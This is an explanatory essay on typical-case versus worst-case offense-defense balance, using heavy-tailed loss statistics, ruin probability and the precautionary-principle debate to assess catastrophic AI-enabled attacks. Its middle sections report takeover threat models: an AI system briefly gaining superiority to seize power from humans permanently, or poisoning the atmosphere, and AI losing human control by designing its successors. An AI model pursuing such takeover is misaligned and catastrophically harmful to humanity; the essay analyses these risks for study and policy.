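# Typical-case and worst-case offense-defense balance in catastrophic attacks

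## Stopping most attacks and limiting the worst one

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Political scientists developed it to explain when states fight. When attacking is easier than defending, a state has more reason to strike and more reason to fear its neighbors. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits the theory to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who published it in 1978. Researchers have since applied it to hacking, engineered disease and artificial intelligence.

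In these newer fields, "offense-defense balance" often covers both how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, defines the balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and describes a shift toward defense as making harms both less likely and less severe. Frequency and severity often fall together, but one can fall without the other. A hospital may block nearly every malicious email and still lose all its records to one intruder who comes in through a trusted supplier. The difference matters most where a single loss could mean ruin, from which a society or a species cannot recover.

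### One pair of opponents, several balances

Glaser and Kaufmann's influential definition of the balance, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to seize territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio above 1 means the attacker must outspend the defender. Lohn cites a military rule of thumb that an invading army needs to be three times as large as the army it faces, which is a ratio of 3 if soldiers cost the same on both sides. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and hacking, applies the idea to computer networks and compares the investment each side needs to win.

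The ratio depends on the attacker's objective, and seizing territory is only one of many. To use invented figures, suppose a bank spends $20 million a year on security. A criminal who wants to read one employee's mail might need $20,000, which gives a ratio of 0.001. A criminal who wants to stop all the bank's payments for a week might need $60 million, which gives a ratio of 3. With the same staff and budget, the bank is at a severe disadvantage against the small theft and has a comfortable advantage against the shutdown. When two states might attack each other, each direction of attack also has its own ratio.

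*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, increases in investment by both sides favor offense when investment is low and defense once it is high enough.

Critics objected that the offense-defense balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics exaggerated the difficulty of measurement. But measurement is difficult for cyberattacks, where Lohn points to cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. He also lists other meanings people give the balance, including the extent of damage, the stability of relations between rivals, the power to coerce, and the inconvenience of defending. He concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

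For catastrophic attacks, the main weakness of a cost ratio is that it leaves out damage. An attack that costs three times as much as the defense against it may be a poor investment for a thief, but a rich attacker with another motive can still afford it. Anyone making a claim about the balance therefore has to specify the attacker, the objective and the outcome measured.

### Typical case and tail case

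The typical-case balance describes which side, offense or defense, has the advantage in most attacks. Its usual measures are the average damage and the share of attacks that succeed. An attack succeeds, or causes a breach, when it gets past every defense meant to stop it. The tail-case balance describes which side has the advantage in the rarest and largest attacks. Its measures are how likely those attacks are and how large they can grow.

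In real cyber loss data, the largest loss can be far bigger than the typical one. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a commercial database of cyber events from 2008 to 2020 and lists 668 losses for the information industry. The median loss was $37,740, and three-quarters of the losses were $1 million or less. The mean was $12.05 million, about 320 times the median, and the largest loss was $5 billion. The mean implies a total of about $8 billion, so the largest loss made up more than 60% of the total. However, fewer than 3% of the events in the database had the loss figures and company details that the analysis required, and Peters and colleagues doubt that all the largest reported sums became actual losses.

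An exceedance curve keeps both ends of such a record in view. For each size of damage, it gives the expected number of events a year at least that large. Insurers use a close relative of it, which gives the probability of exceeding each loss within a year. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper, works through a small hypothetical case with five classes of hurricane:

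| Hurricane | Yearly probability | Loss | Probability of a loss this large or larger | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.003 | 15,000,000 | 0.0030 | 333 |
| Category 4 | 0.006 | 8,000,000 | 0.0090 | 111 |
| Category 3 | 0.011 | 5,000,000 | 0.0199 | 50 |
| Category 2 | 0.030 | 3,000,000 | 0.0493 | 20 |
| Category 1 | 0.040 | 1,000,000 | 0.0873 | 11 |

The fourth column is cumulative from the top row down. The chance of losing at least 8 million in a year is the chance that a Category 5 or Category 4 storm strikes, and each lower row adds one more class of storm. The return period is 1 divided by that chance. Multiplying each loss by its own probability and adding the results gives an average annual loss of 278,000.

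If the owners strengthen their buildings so that Category 1 and 2 storms do no harm, the average annual loss falls by 47%, and the chance of any loss in a given year falls from about 8.7% to 2%. But the chance of the extreme loss, 15 million, stays at 0.3%.

Safety engineers draw the same kind of curve for deaths and call it an FN curve, for frequency and number. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* describes the vertical scale as the number of events a year with consequences greater than a given size. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department published an FN curve for a waste-treatment plant that covers 1 to 10,000 deaths and marks zones of acceptable and unacceptable risk. The chart also gives the expected loss of life as a single number, about six deaths per million years, but the zones apply to the whole curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering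 textbook, notes that the curve can use any measurable quantity instead of deaths, including money or the area of flooded wetland.

The expected number of events in a year is close to the probability of at least one only when events are rare. If events occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r). This is almost exactly 0.001 when r is 0.001, but it is practically 1 whether r is 10 or 100. A curve of probabilities therefore cannot distinguish ten breaches a year from a hundred, so the expected number is a better measure for attacks.

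The typical-case and worst-case balances diverge when a defense works better against ordinary attacks than against the largest ones. If a defense instead stops nine in ten attacks of every size, the whole curve drops to a tenth of its height, and the largest attacks become rarer by the same factor as ordinary ones.

### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

The more slowly the curve falls at its far end, the more the largest events matter. It falls quickly for human height and much more slowly for city population. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

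A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution, where every equal step in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. For example, if losses of at least $20 million are half as frequent as losses of at least $10 million, then in an exponential distribution each further $10 million halves the frequency again, and losses of at least $110 million are about a thousand times rarer than losses of at least $10 million. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, in which the probability of damage greater than x is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, doubling the size halves the frequency, and losses of at least $110 million are only 11 times rarer than losses of at least $10 million.

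A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The mean loss is finite only if a is above 1, and the variance, which measures the spread around the mean, is finite only if a is above 2. If we divide all possible losses into bands, each ten times as large as the band below, a band's contribution to the mean is roughly its size multiplied by its frequency, or x multiplied by x^(−a). When a is above 1, each band contributes less than the one before, and the sum settles at a finite value. When a is exactly 1, every band contributes the same amount, so the sum grows without end. When a is below 1, the higher bands contribute more than the lower ones, and the sum again grows without end. The threshold for the variance is 2 because the variance depends on the square of the size.

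| Tail exponent | A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | finite | finite |
| 2 | 100 | infinite | finite |
| 1.5 | about 32 | infinite | finite |
| 1 | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.8 | about 6 | infinite | infinite |

Any real list of losses has a finite average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that the average of one such sample is no reliable guide to the next, because now and then a sample contains an event so large that it swamps the rest. Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, add that the law of large numbers fails when the mean is infinite. Collecting more data does not bring the average closer to a true value, since no finite true value exists. When the exponent is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but the average of a sample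 has no finite variance and does not follow a bell curve, so standard error bars are misleading.

Even when the mean is finite, a few events can account for most of the total damage. Under Newman's formula, the largest 1% of events cause about 5% of all damage when the tail exponent is 3, about 22% when it is 1.5, and about 66% when it is 1.1. The size of the largest event also grows with the number of events, roughly as that number raised to the power 1/a, where a is the tail exponent. At an exponent of 1.5, a sample with a thousand times as many events has a largest event about a hundred times as big.

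Published exponents follow two conventions. Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which describes how common events are near a given size, while the tail exponent describes how common events are above it. The density exponent is always larger by 1. Newman generated a million random numbers with a density exponent of 2.5, and their tail exponent was 1.5. Corral and González report density exponents, as does *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), a standard reference on fitting such curves. *Anomalous Platelet Transport & Fat-Tailed Distributions* (2020), a paper on blood flow, reports the tail exponent. A reader who mistakes a density exponent of 1.8 for a tail exponent will conclude that the mean is finite, when the tail exponent is 0.8 and the mean is infinite. Every exponent from here on is a tail exponent, converted where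 the source reports a density exponent.

Not every heavy tail is a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested many data sets that other researchers had claimed followed power laws, and found several that could not reasonably do so. Corral and González found that a log-normal distribution described wildfires and sinkholes better. Where a power law fits, it usually fits only over a limited range of sizes, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) stresses.

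One reason for the limited range is truncation, meaning anything that stops damage from growing past some size. A fire cannot burn more forest than there is, and an attack cannot kill more people than are alive. Such a ceiling makes the mean finite at any tail exponent, but the mean may then depend heavily on how high the ceiling is. At an exponent of 0.8, raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million times the smallest loss makes the mean almost five times as large.

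### Two regimes, worked through

In a hypothetical example, two societies, A and B, each face 1,000 ordinary attacks a year, and each successful attack costs $10 million. In A, 10% of the attacks succeed, compared with only 1% in B. But B also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $500 billion, perhaps through a common-cause failure, in which a single flaw defeats several layers of defense at once.

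| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breaches a year | 100 | 10 |
| Expected yearly loss from them | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss from the extreme attack | none | $0.5 billion |
| Total expected yearly loss | $1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Largest single loss | $10 million | $500 billion |

Attacks succeed a tenth as often in regime B as in regime A, and B's expected loss is lower, but its worst attack is 50,000 times as large as anything in A. The exceedance curves therefore cross. At a threshold of $10 million, A has about ten times as many events a year as B. Above $10 million, A has none, while B still has one per thousand years at every threshold up to $500 billion.

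The inhabitants of regime B would probably not know this from experience. There is about a 95% chance that the extreme attack never happens in 50 years, in which case their records would show steady losses of around $0.1 billion a year, a sixth of the true expected figure. The ranking by expected loss is also fragile. It reverses if the yearly chance of the extreme attack is above 1 in 556 instead of 1 in 1,000. These rates would be hard to tell apart, because even a thousand years of records would contain an average of 1.8 extreme attacks at the higher rate and one at the lower. The ranking also reverses if the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 but the damage exceeds $900 billion. Under either change, regime B becomes worse on average too, although its defenders still stop 99% of ordinary attacks.

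## The dispute over what stable averages show about AI

People who expect AI to leave the offense-defense balance roughly unchanged can point to a long record of stability. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues that new technology transformed hacking, war and biology without giving attackers or defenders a lasting advantage. He places the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to be different. His critics reply that the record measures the wrong quantity, or that it could look just as stable shortly before a catastrophe.

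### The case for stability

Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million. Tabarrok observes that viruses and ransomware still never came to threaten a large share of the internet's economic output, and that no major country gained a decisive advantage, though someone in the 1970s might have predicted disaster if told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers in line with growth in the economy and in the part of it that moved online.

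He also uses a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. In biology, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks.

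Tabarrok suggests, in an explanation he calls underdeveloped, that attackers also have to defend. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need good security of their own. Because each side needs both skills, a technology that favors attack or defense may not change the balance of power much. He still expects AI to change society enormously, but more as the industrial revolution did than by enabling small groups to destroy countries.

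A related essay, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, attributes the stability to defenders' spending. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a US president, and the Secret Service responded with an armored car and bulletproof glass. Likewise, if $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the carrier. A new weapon therefore won't cost the defender more than the damage it could do, and the greater that damage, the more defenders can afford to spend on stopping it.

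### Gaps in the record

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that the balance is specific to a pair of opponents, usually in a dispute over territory, while the graph adds up deaths worldwide. The theory also links deaths to the balance in two opposite ways. Wars should be more frequent when offense has the advantage but longer when defense does, and long wars can kill more people, as the First World War did.

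Cullen suggests looking at conquest instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and Cullen is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, adds military examples, such as cannons ending the defensive advantage of castles, and machine guns and barbed wire later favoring defenders. The balance between armies could have shifted many times while deaths per head stayed within the same range.

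The evidence from computing and biology has weaknesses too. People put valuable things online only when they expect they can protect them, so losses may be tolerable partly because people are cautious about what they connect. Sequencing only reads DNA, whereas an attacker has to produce a pathogen and spread it, so the cost of sequencing indicates the cost of an attack only indirectly at best.

Even a perfect record could miss the events that matter most, as 50 years of records in regime B probably would. The war graph covers roughly 600 years and would still have about a 55% chance of missing such a 1-in-1,000-year event. The writer gwern, also replying to Tabarrok, gives the example of nuclear weapons that nobody has deployed. Bombs with the force of several billion tons of TNT appear feasible, as do "salted" bombs, which would contaminate land with long-lasting radiation. They have no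 practical use for a government that would have to live with the global effects. Perhaps fewer than ten countries have ever been in a position to consider building them, so their absence is evidence about the choices of a few governments, not about a physical limit on destruction. Human extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to study it.

### Short-lived advantages and attackers with nothing to protect

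A temporary advantage may be enough to defeat an opponent permanently. Cullen notes that states have often conquered or wiped out other societies, and that a later return to balance did not help the losers. An AI system would likewise need superiority only long enough to take power from humans permanently. Such an episode could easily be missed on the graph of war deaths, especially because the graph's logarithmic scale makes the swings look smaller.

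Cullen also doubts that every attacker has to become a defender. An AI system in conflict with humanity could choose a weapon that does it little harm. In his deliberately crude example, it poisons the atmosphere, which would kill most people but might hardly affect machines that no longer depended on human labor. Wei Dai and David Manheim similarly argue in comments on Tabarrok's essay that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to defend. Tabarrok's explanation is therefore reassuring only about rivals who expect to survive and keep what they win.

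The argument from spending depends on defenders having the time and the motive to adapt. The Secret Service could learn from earlier assassinations, which would be impossible after an attack that left no survivors. Countermeasures can also be burdensome to use. Chris Said, another of Tabarrok's commenters, imagines hundreds of engineered viruses that require hundreds of vaccines, even if AI makes each one easy to develop. The motive may also be weaker for pandemics, because protection benefits everyone, whereas a navy keeps the whole benefit of protecting its carrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that individual organizations may invest too little in society's resilience because the benefits are so widely spread.

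The balance can also shift when attackers and defenders improve equally. Suppose each side searches a random 1% of a large program for flaws, and defenders repair everything they find before anyone can exploit it. The chance that only the attackers find a particular flaw is 1% × 99%, or about 1%. If AI lets both sides search ten times as much, the chance rises to 10% × 90%, or 9%. It peaks at 25% when each side searches half the program and falls to zero when both search all of it.

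Garfinkel and Dafoe found this offense-then-defense pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. They suggest it may help explain the effects of AI applications that essentially scale up existing capabilities. In an exchange under Tabarrok's essay, Marcel D describes a simple simulation in which larger budgets on both sides helped attackers most when there was a large area to search, but cautions that the results are not very reliable.

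### Whether the worst wars have become deadlier

Cullen was originally also concerned that the war graph's peaks had risen even though its average had not. On Cullen's reading, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several did in each later century. Conflicts that killed more than 20 per 100,000 also seemed to become steadily more common. Cullen took this as a sign that the destructive power of weapons had grown faster than protection against them. Even so, the worst wars had killed barely 1% of humanity, and Cullen did not think a war of extinction was likely.

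Vasco Grilo objected that when war deaths have a heavy tail, a slight rise in the worst cases is not enough to establish a trend. By his count, each century's highest 15-year death rate rose from one century to the next three times and fell twice. In May 2024 Cullen replied that this comment and Grilo's statistical work on extinction through war had made Cullen significantly less confident in the argument.

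A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepted the pattern but argued that it arose because wars in different regions used to happen at different times and now happen together. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, by the commenter's figure, yet it hardly affected the world total. The world wars involved a large part of the planet at once, so they could kill a larger share of humanity even with a lower death rate in the countries that fought.

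This explanation does not need to assume deadlier weapons, but it also shows how the worst case can get worse while the average stays stable. For example, ten regions with equal populations might each lose 4% of their people in one war per century. If the wars fall in ten different decades, the world loses 0.4% of its people in every decade. If they all fall in the same decade, the world loses 4% in that decade and none in the other nine. The century's average is the same in both cases, but the worst decade is ten times as bad when the wars coincide.

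### The tail argument for AI

The case for worrying about AI despite a stable average rests on four premises:

1. Defenses can stop most attacks and still miss rare, very large ones.
2. The rare, very large attacks account for much of the harm.
3. Society could not recover from some of them.
4. AI increases their likelihood or size faster than defenses can limit them.

If the first three premises are true, a good record against ordinary attacks is weak evidence of safety. Concluding that AI makes matters worse also requires the last premise, the one Tabarrok disputes. He allows that AI might cross some threshold or differ from every earlier technology, but says such claims need a lot of evidence.

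Defenses could succeed against most attacks and still miss the largest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which the attacker adapts to the defense. When defenders use AI to improve detection, detectable harm falls to zero, but irreversible harm in the tail rises by a factor of 2.7 because the attacker shifts toward it. When they use the same AI capability for prevention, tail harm falls to zero as well. The model also implies that adding copies of the same AI monitor cannot remove the errors they all share.

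*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares two ways of defending computer systems. Spending only on finding flaws early makes compromises less likely but does not shorten the ones that occur. When attacks are very cheap, also investing in a faster response reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units. This result is weaker support for the premise, because early discovery makes long compromises rarer in the same proportion as short ones. Both results come from models rather than records of real attacks, and they depend on the models' assumptions.

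The share of harm caused by the largest attacks depends on the field. In the cyber losses that Peters and colleagues analyzed, a single reported loss made up more than 60% of the total. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus on extreme outcomes but don't estimate their share of total harm. They stress that a small release of a self-replicating pathogen could grow into a worldwide calamity. They want society's tolerance for the risk of losing control of AI to stay near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

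Hendrycks and colleagues also hold that some losses would be permanent. They warn that if AI systems begin to design their own successors and people lose control of the process, there may be no way to return to a safer state. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They say it is uncertain how likely a loss of control is, but that the harm could be extreme and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts they cite consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

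The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues believe it does in biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a cure takes longer than creating and releasing a new pathogen, and the pathogen multiplies in the meantime. Power and water systems may run for years or decades without security updates because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's developer has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. Their claim is broader than the tail argument requires, since they think attackers have a general advantage in these fields, not only in the rarest attacks.

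Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, leave the question open for cyberattacks. An AI system that finds software flaws can help whichever side uses it first, and in one competition such a system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, partly because better detection also increases the number of recorded attacks. In biosecurity, they cite one study that finds offense already has the advantage and suggests that AI may increase it.

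Slow adoption of defenses could give attackers the advantage even if AI is equally useful to both sides. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that a theoretical advantage for defenders means little if companies do not invest in defense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many organizations struggle with basic security, and that automated attacks might compromise a system within minutes, before human defenders can respond. But past attempts to forecast changes in the offense-defense balance often failed, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy outlet.

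A direct test would compare how much AI adds to the largest attacks with how much it adds to the defenses against them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates only the first quantity for cyberattacks and sets the help that AI gives defenders to zero. Its reason is that defensive AI is most mature against common, low-skill attacks, so the omission matters least for intrusions by elite hackers. If that is correct, AI is improving the typical-case balance more than the tail-case balance. However, the paper presents this claim as a judgment, without measurements to support it, and recommends controlled trials on simulated networks to estimate AI's effects on attacks.

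## Expected damage or the probability of ruin as the measure

If AI mainly helps defenders against common, low-skill attacks, a security agency could truthfully report progress every year while the danger of an unrecoverable loss stayed the same or grew. Whether defense is improving depends on whether the agency measures the share of attacks stopped, the expected damage, the average damage in the worst cases, or the probability of ruin.

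### Four measures applied to one country

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country faces 10,000 attacks a year and stops 9,900 of them. The other 100 cost it a total of $1 billion in 97.9% of years, $20 billion in 2% of years, and $2 trillion in the remaining 0.1%.

The share of attacks stopped is 1 − (breaches ÷ attempts), which is 99% here. This share doesn't show how many attempts there were or how much damage each breach does. If attackers try twice as often and the share stays at 99%, the country suffers twice as many breaches.

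Expected damage, the sum of each loss times its probability, is (0.979 × 1) + (0.02 × 20) + (0.001 × 2,000), or about $3.4 billion a year. A country that lost $3.4 billion every year would have the same expected damage but no catastrophic years.

Banks and insurers also look at bad years separately. If L is the year's loss, value at risk at a confidence level c is the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − c. At the 99% level it is $20 billion in this example, because only one year in a thousand is worse. Value at risk leaves out how much worse that year is. Expected shortfall includes it, by averaging the losses in the worst 1 − c of years:

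ES(c) = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from c to 1

The worst 1% of years consist of the 0.1% that cost $2 trillion and another 0.9% that cost $20 billion, so the expected shortfall is $218 billion.

The probability of ruin is P(L ≥ R), where R is the smallest loss from which the country could not recover. Suppose R is $10 trillion. The table shows how the measures change if the worst possible loss grows from $2 trillion to $20 trillion and everything else stays the same.

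| Measure | Worst loss $2 trillion | Worst loss $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 99% | 99% |
| Expected yearly damage | $3.4 billion | $21.4 billion |
| Value at risk (99%) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected shortfall (99%) | $218 billion | $2,018 billion |
| Yearly probability of ruin | 0 | 0.1% |

The share of attacks stopped and the value at risk stay the same, although an attack can now destroy the country.

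Expected shortfall is highly sensitive to the size of the worst losses, but it is hard to estimate when losses have a heavy tail. For a power law with tail exponent a, expected shortfall equals value at risk multiplied by a/(a − 1). This multiplier is 1.5 when the exponent is 3, 3 when it is 1.5, and 11 when it is 1.1. When the exponent is 1 or below, both expected shortfall and the mean are infinite. A small error in the exponent can therefore change the estimate severalfold when the exponent is close to 1.

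Expected damage is also hard to estimate reliably when the distribution of damage has a fat tail. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that, for a power law with an exponent of about 1.13, an average would need 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

The probability of ruin leaves out all recoverable damage. In this example, a country that lost $9 trillion every year would have a zero probability of ruin. Analysts also have to decide how much damage a society cannot recover from, and estimate the probability of an event that has never happened to that society.

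### How ruin accumulates

If the probability of ruin is p each year and the years are independent, a society survives T years with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of ruin at some point in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.99% |

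Recoverable losses accumulate too, but growth can make up for them. An economy that loses half its output and then grows by 2% a year returns to its original output after 35 years. If it loses 99%, it needs about 233 years. If it loses everything, no growth rate will bring it back, because any multiple of zero is zero. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, meaning one that a process never leaves once it enters.

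The average outcome can be good even when ruin is likely. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round, with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the gambler's expected wealth by 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089, so after 100 rounds it is about 5,000 times the original sum. Yet there is a 63% chance that the gambler has nothing. The average is high because in the other 37% of cases the gambler's money has multiplied nearly 14,000 times. Humanity has only one run, so it can't collect that average as an investor who backed thousands of independent gamblers could.

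Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Their reason is that a small risk of ruin that seems reasonable once will seem just as reasonable the next time, and with enough repetitions ruin becomes practically certain.

A society can avoid ruin indefinitely if the yearly risk keeps shrinking. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth each year. The chance of never being ruined is then about 61%, even over an unlimited future, whereas a risk that stayed at 1% would eventually lead to ruin.

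### A rule against any risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and their co-authors propose a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should avoid possible serious harm without waiting for proof. Under their version, nobody should take an action that might cause severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide until its supporters show with near-certainty that it is safe.

They justify the rule by measuring harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

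Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out every option, including doing nothing, because almost any option has some conceivable path to catastrophe. If every option has infinite expected harm, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid paralysis by limiting the rule to harm that could spread worldwide and be irreversible. For local harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They also treat some risks as practically zero, reasoning that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops, but consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood.

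Because of these limits, applying the rule still requires the judgments of probability it was meant to avoid. Taleb and his colleagues infer from the long record of evolution that natural changes are safe and engineered ones may not be. The economist Martin Weitzman also wanted policy to take extreme risks seriously, but he drew the opposite conclusion about modified crops from the same record. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that nature has already tried countless genetic combinations, so plants bred for human purposes are unlikely to outcompete wild ones.

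A strict rule can also block technologies that would reduce other risks. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% yearly risk of ruin, or about 18% over a century. A new defensive technology would halve the yearly risk but has a one-time 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. Adopting it would lower the total risk over the century to 9.6%. Minimizing the total probability of ruin therefore means adopting the technology, but a ban on every action that could cause ruin would forbid it.

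Weitzman recognizes the difficulty in climate policy, where nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the ocean floor have extreme risks of their own. He asks whether a precautionary principle would freeze all progress if people took it too literally, and admits he does not know the full answer.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman arrived at his own precautionary principle through standard economics. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the formula he uses, the value of one more unit of consumption is C^(−η), where C is the level of consumption and η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, a society whose consumption falls by 90% values an extra unit 100 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, that value rises without limit.

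He combines this with uncertainty about how widely outcomes can vary. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. People have to estimate the width from limited observations, which include few or no extreme events. Averaging over all the widths that remain possible produces a distribution with a heavy tail, even though each bell curve has a thin one.

In that tail, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with that size. The exponential rise eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite, however many observations people have.

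To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption below which society dies. He derives this minimum from λ, the value society places on its survival relative to its present consumption. His dismal theorem shows that the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ increases.

The choice of λ can determine the policy. When η is 2, the share of consumption that society should give up to remove a probability p of a life-ending catastrophe is pλ/(1 + pλ). Weitzman's example has a probability of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, which gives a share of 83%. At the same probability, the share is 33% with a λ of 100, which is close to common estimates for the life of one person, and 98% with a λ of 10,000.

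### Objections to unlimited losses

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2010) rejects the idea that an extra unit of consumption could ever have infinite value. He accepts that the value should be very large when consumption is near zero, since people would be dying. But if that value has any upper limit, the expected benefit of preventing a disaster is finite, however heavy the tail of the probability distribution.

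A heavy tail may not justify a stronger policy. Pindyck compares two distributions of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The heavy-tailed one gives a 4.1% chance of 10°C or more, compared with 0.7% for the thin-tailed one, but the thin-tailed one makes moderate warming more likely. In his main example, prevention has a higher expected benefit under the thin-tailed distribution if the value of extra consumption stops rising before warming reaches nearly 10°C.

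Weitzman had anticipated the proposal to impose a limit, and replied that it replaces infinity with a large number that depends on a limit nobody knows how to choose. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of this literature, shows that the answer is sometimes as sensitive to the limit as he feared. In one model it describes, society should give up 10% of its consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption cannot fall below 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if it can fall to a ten-millionth of that level.

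Other limits matter much less. Another model caps the rise in temperature, and the amount worth paying stays between 3% and 5% of consumption whether the cap is 20°C or 50°C. But that model assumes 11°C of warming would cost only a fifth of economic output, while Weitzman thought 10°C to 20°C might effectively destroy the planet as people know it.

The choice of policy does not always depend on the exact expected damage. Conte and Kelly cite an estimate that eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. If preventing the risk is worth more than that, zero emissions is justified whether the expected damage is finite or infinite.

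In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorts criticisms of the theorem into three groups. Some critics deny that it bears on cost-benefit analysis, some doubt the heavy tails, and others, like Pindyck, question the assumed value of consumption near zero. Millner finds only the last objection robust, because modifying the theorem resolves the others. But he shows that a society's loss can be unlimited even if each individual's loss is limited. In some cases, the most risk-averse people determine the result, even if they are a tiny fraction of the population.

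If losses are unlimited, the most improbable events also dominate every decision. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines a killer asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original formula, society should pay whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10^10 or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic because societies tolerate a tiny chance of disaster when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

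There would also be no money left for other dangers. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Preventing all twelve would take 120% of GDP.

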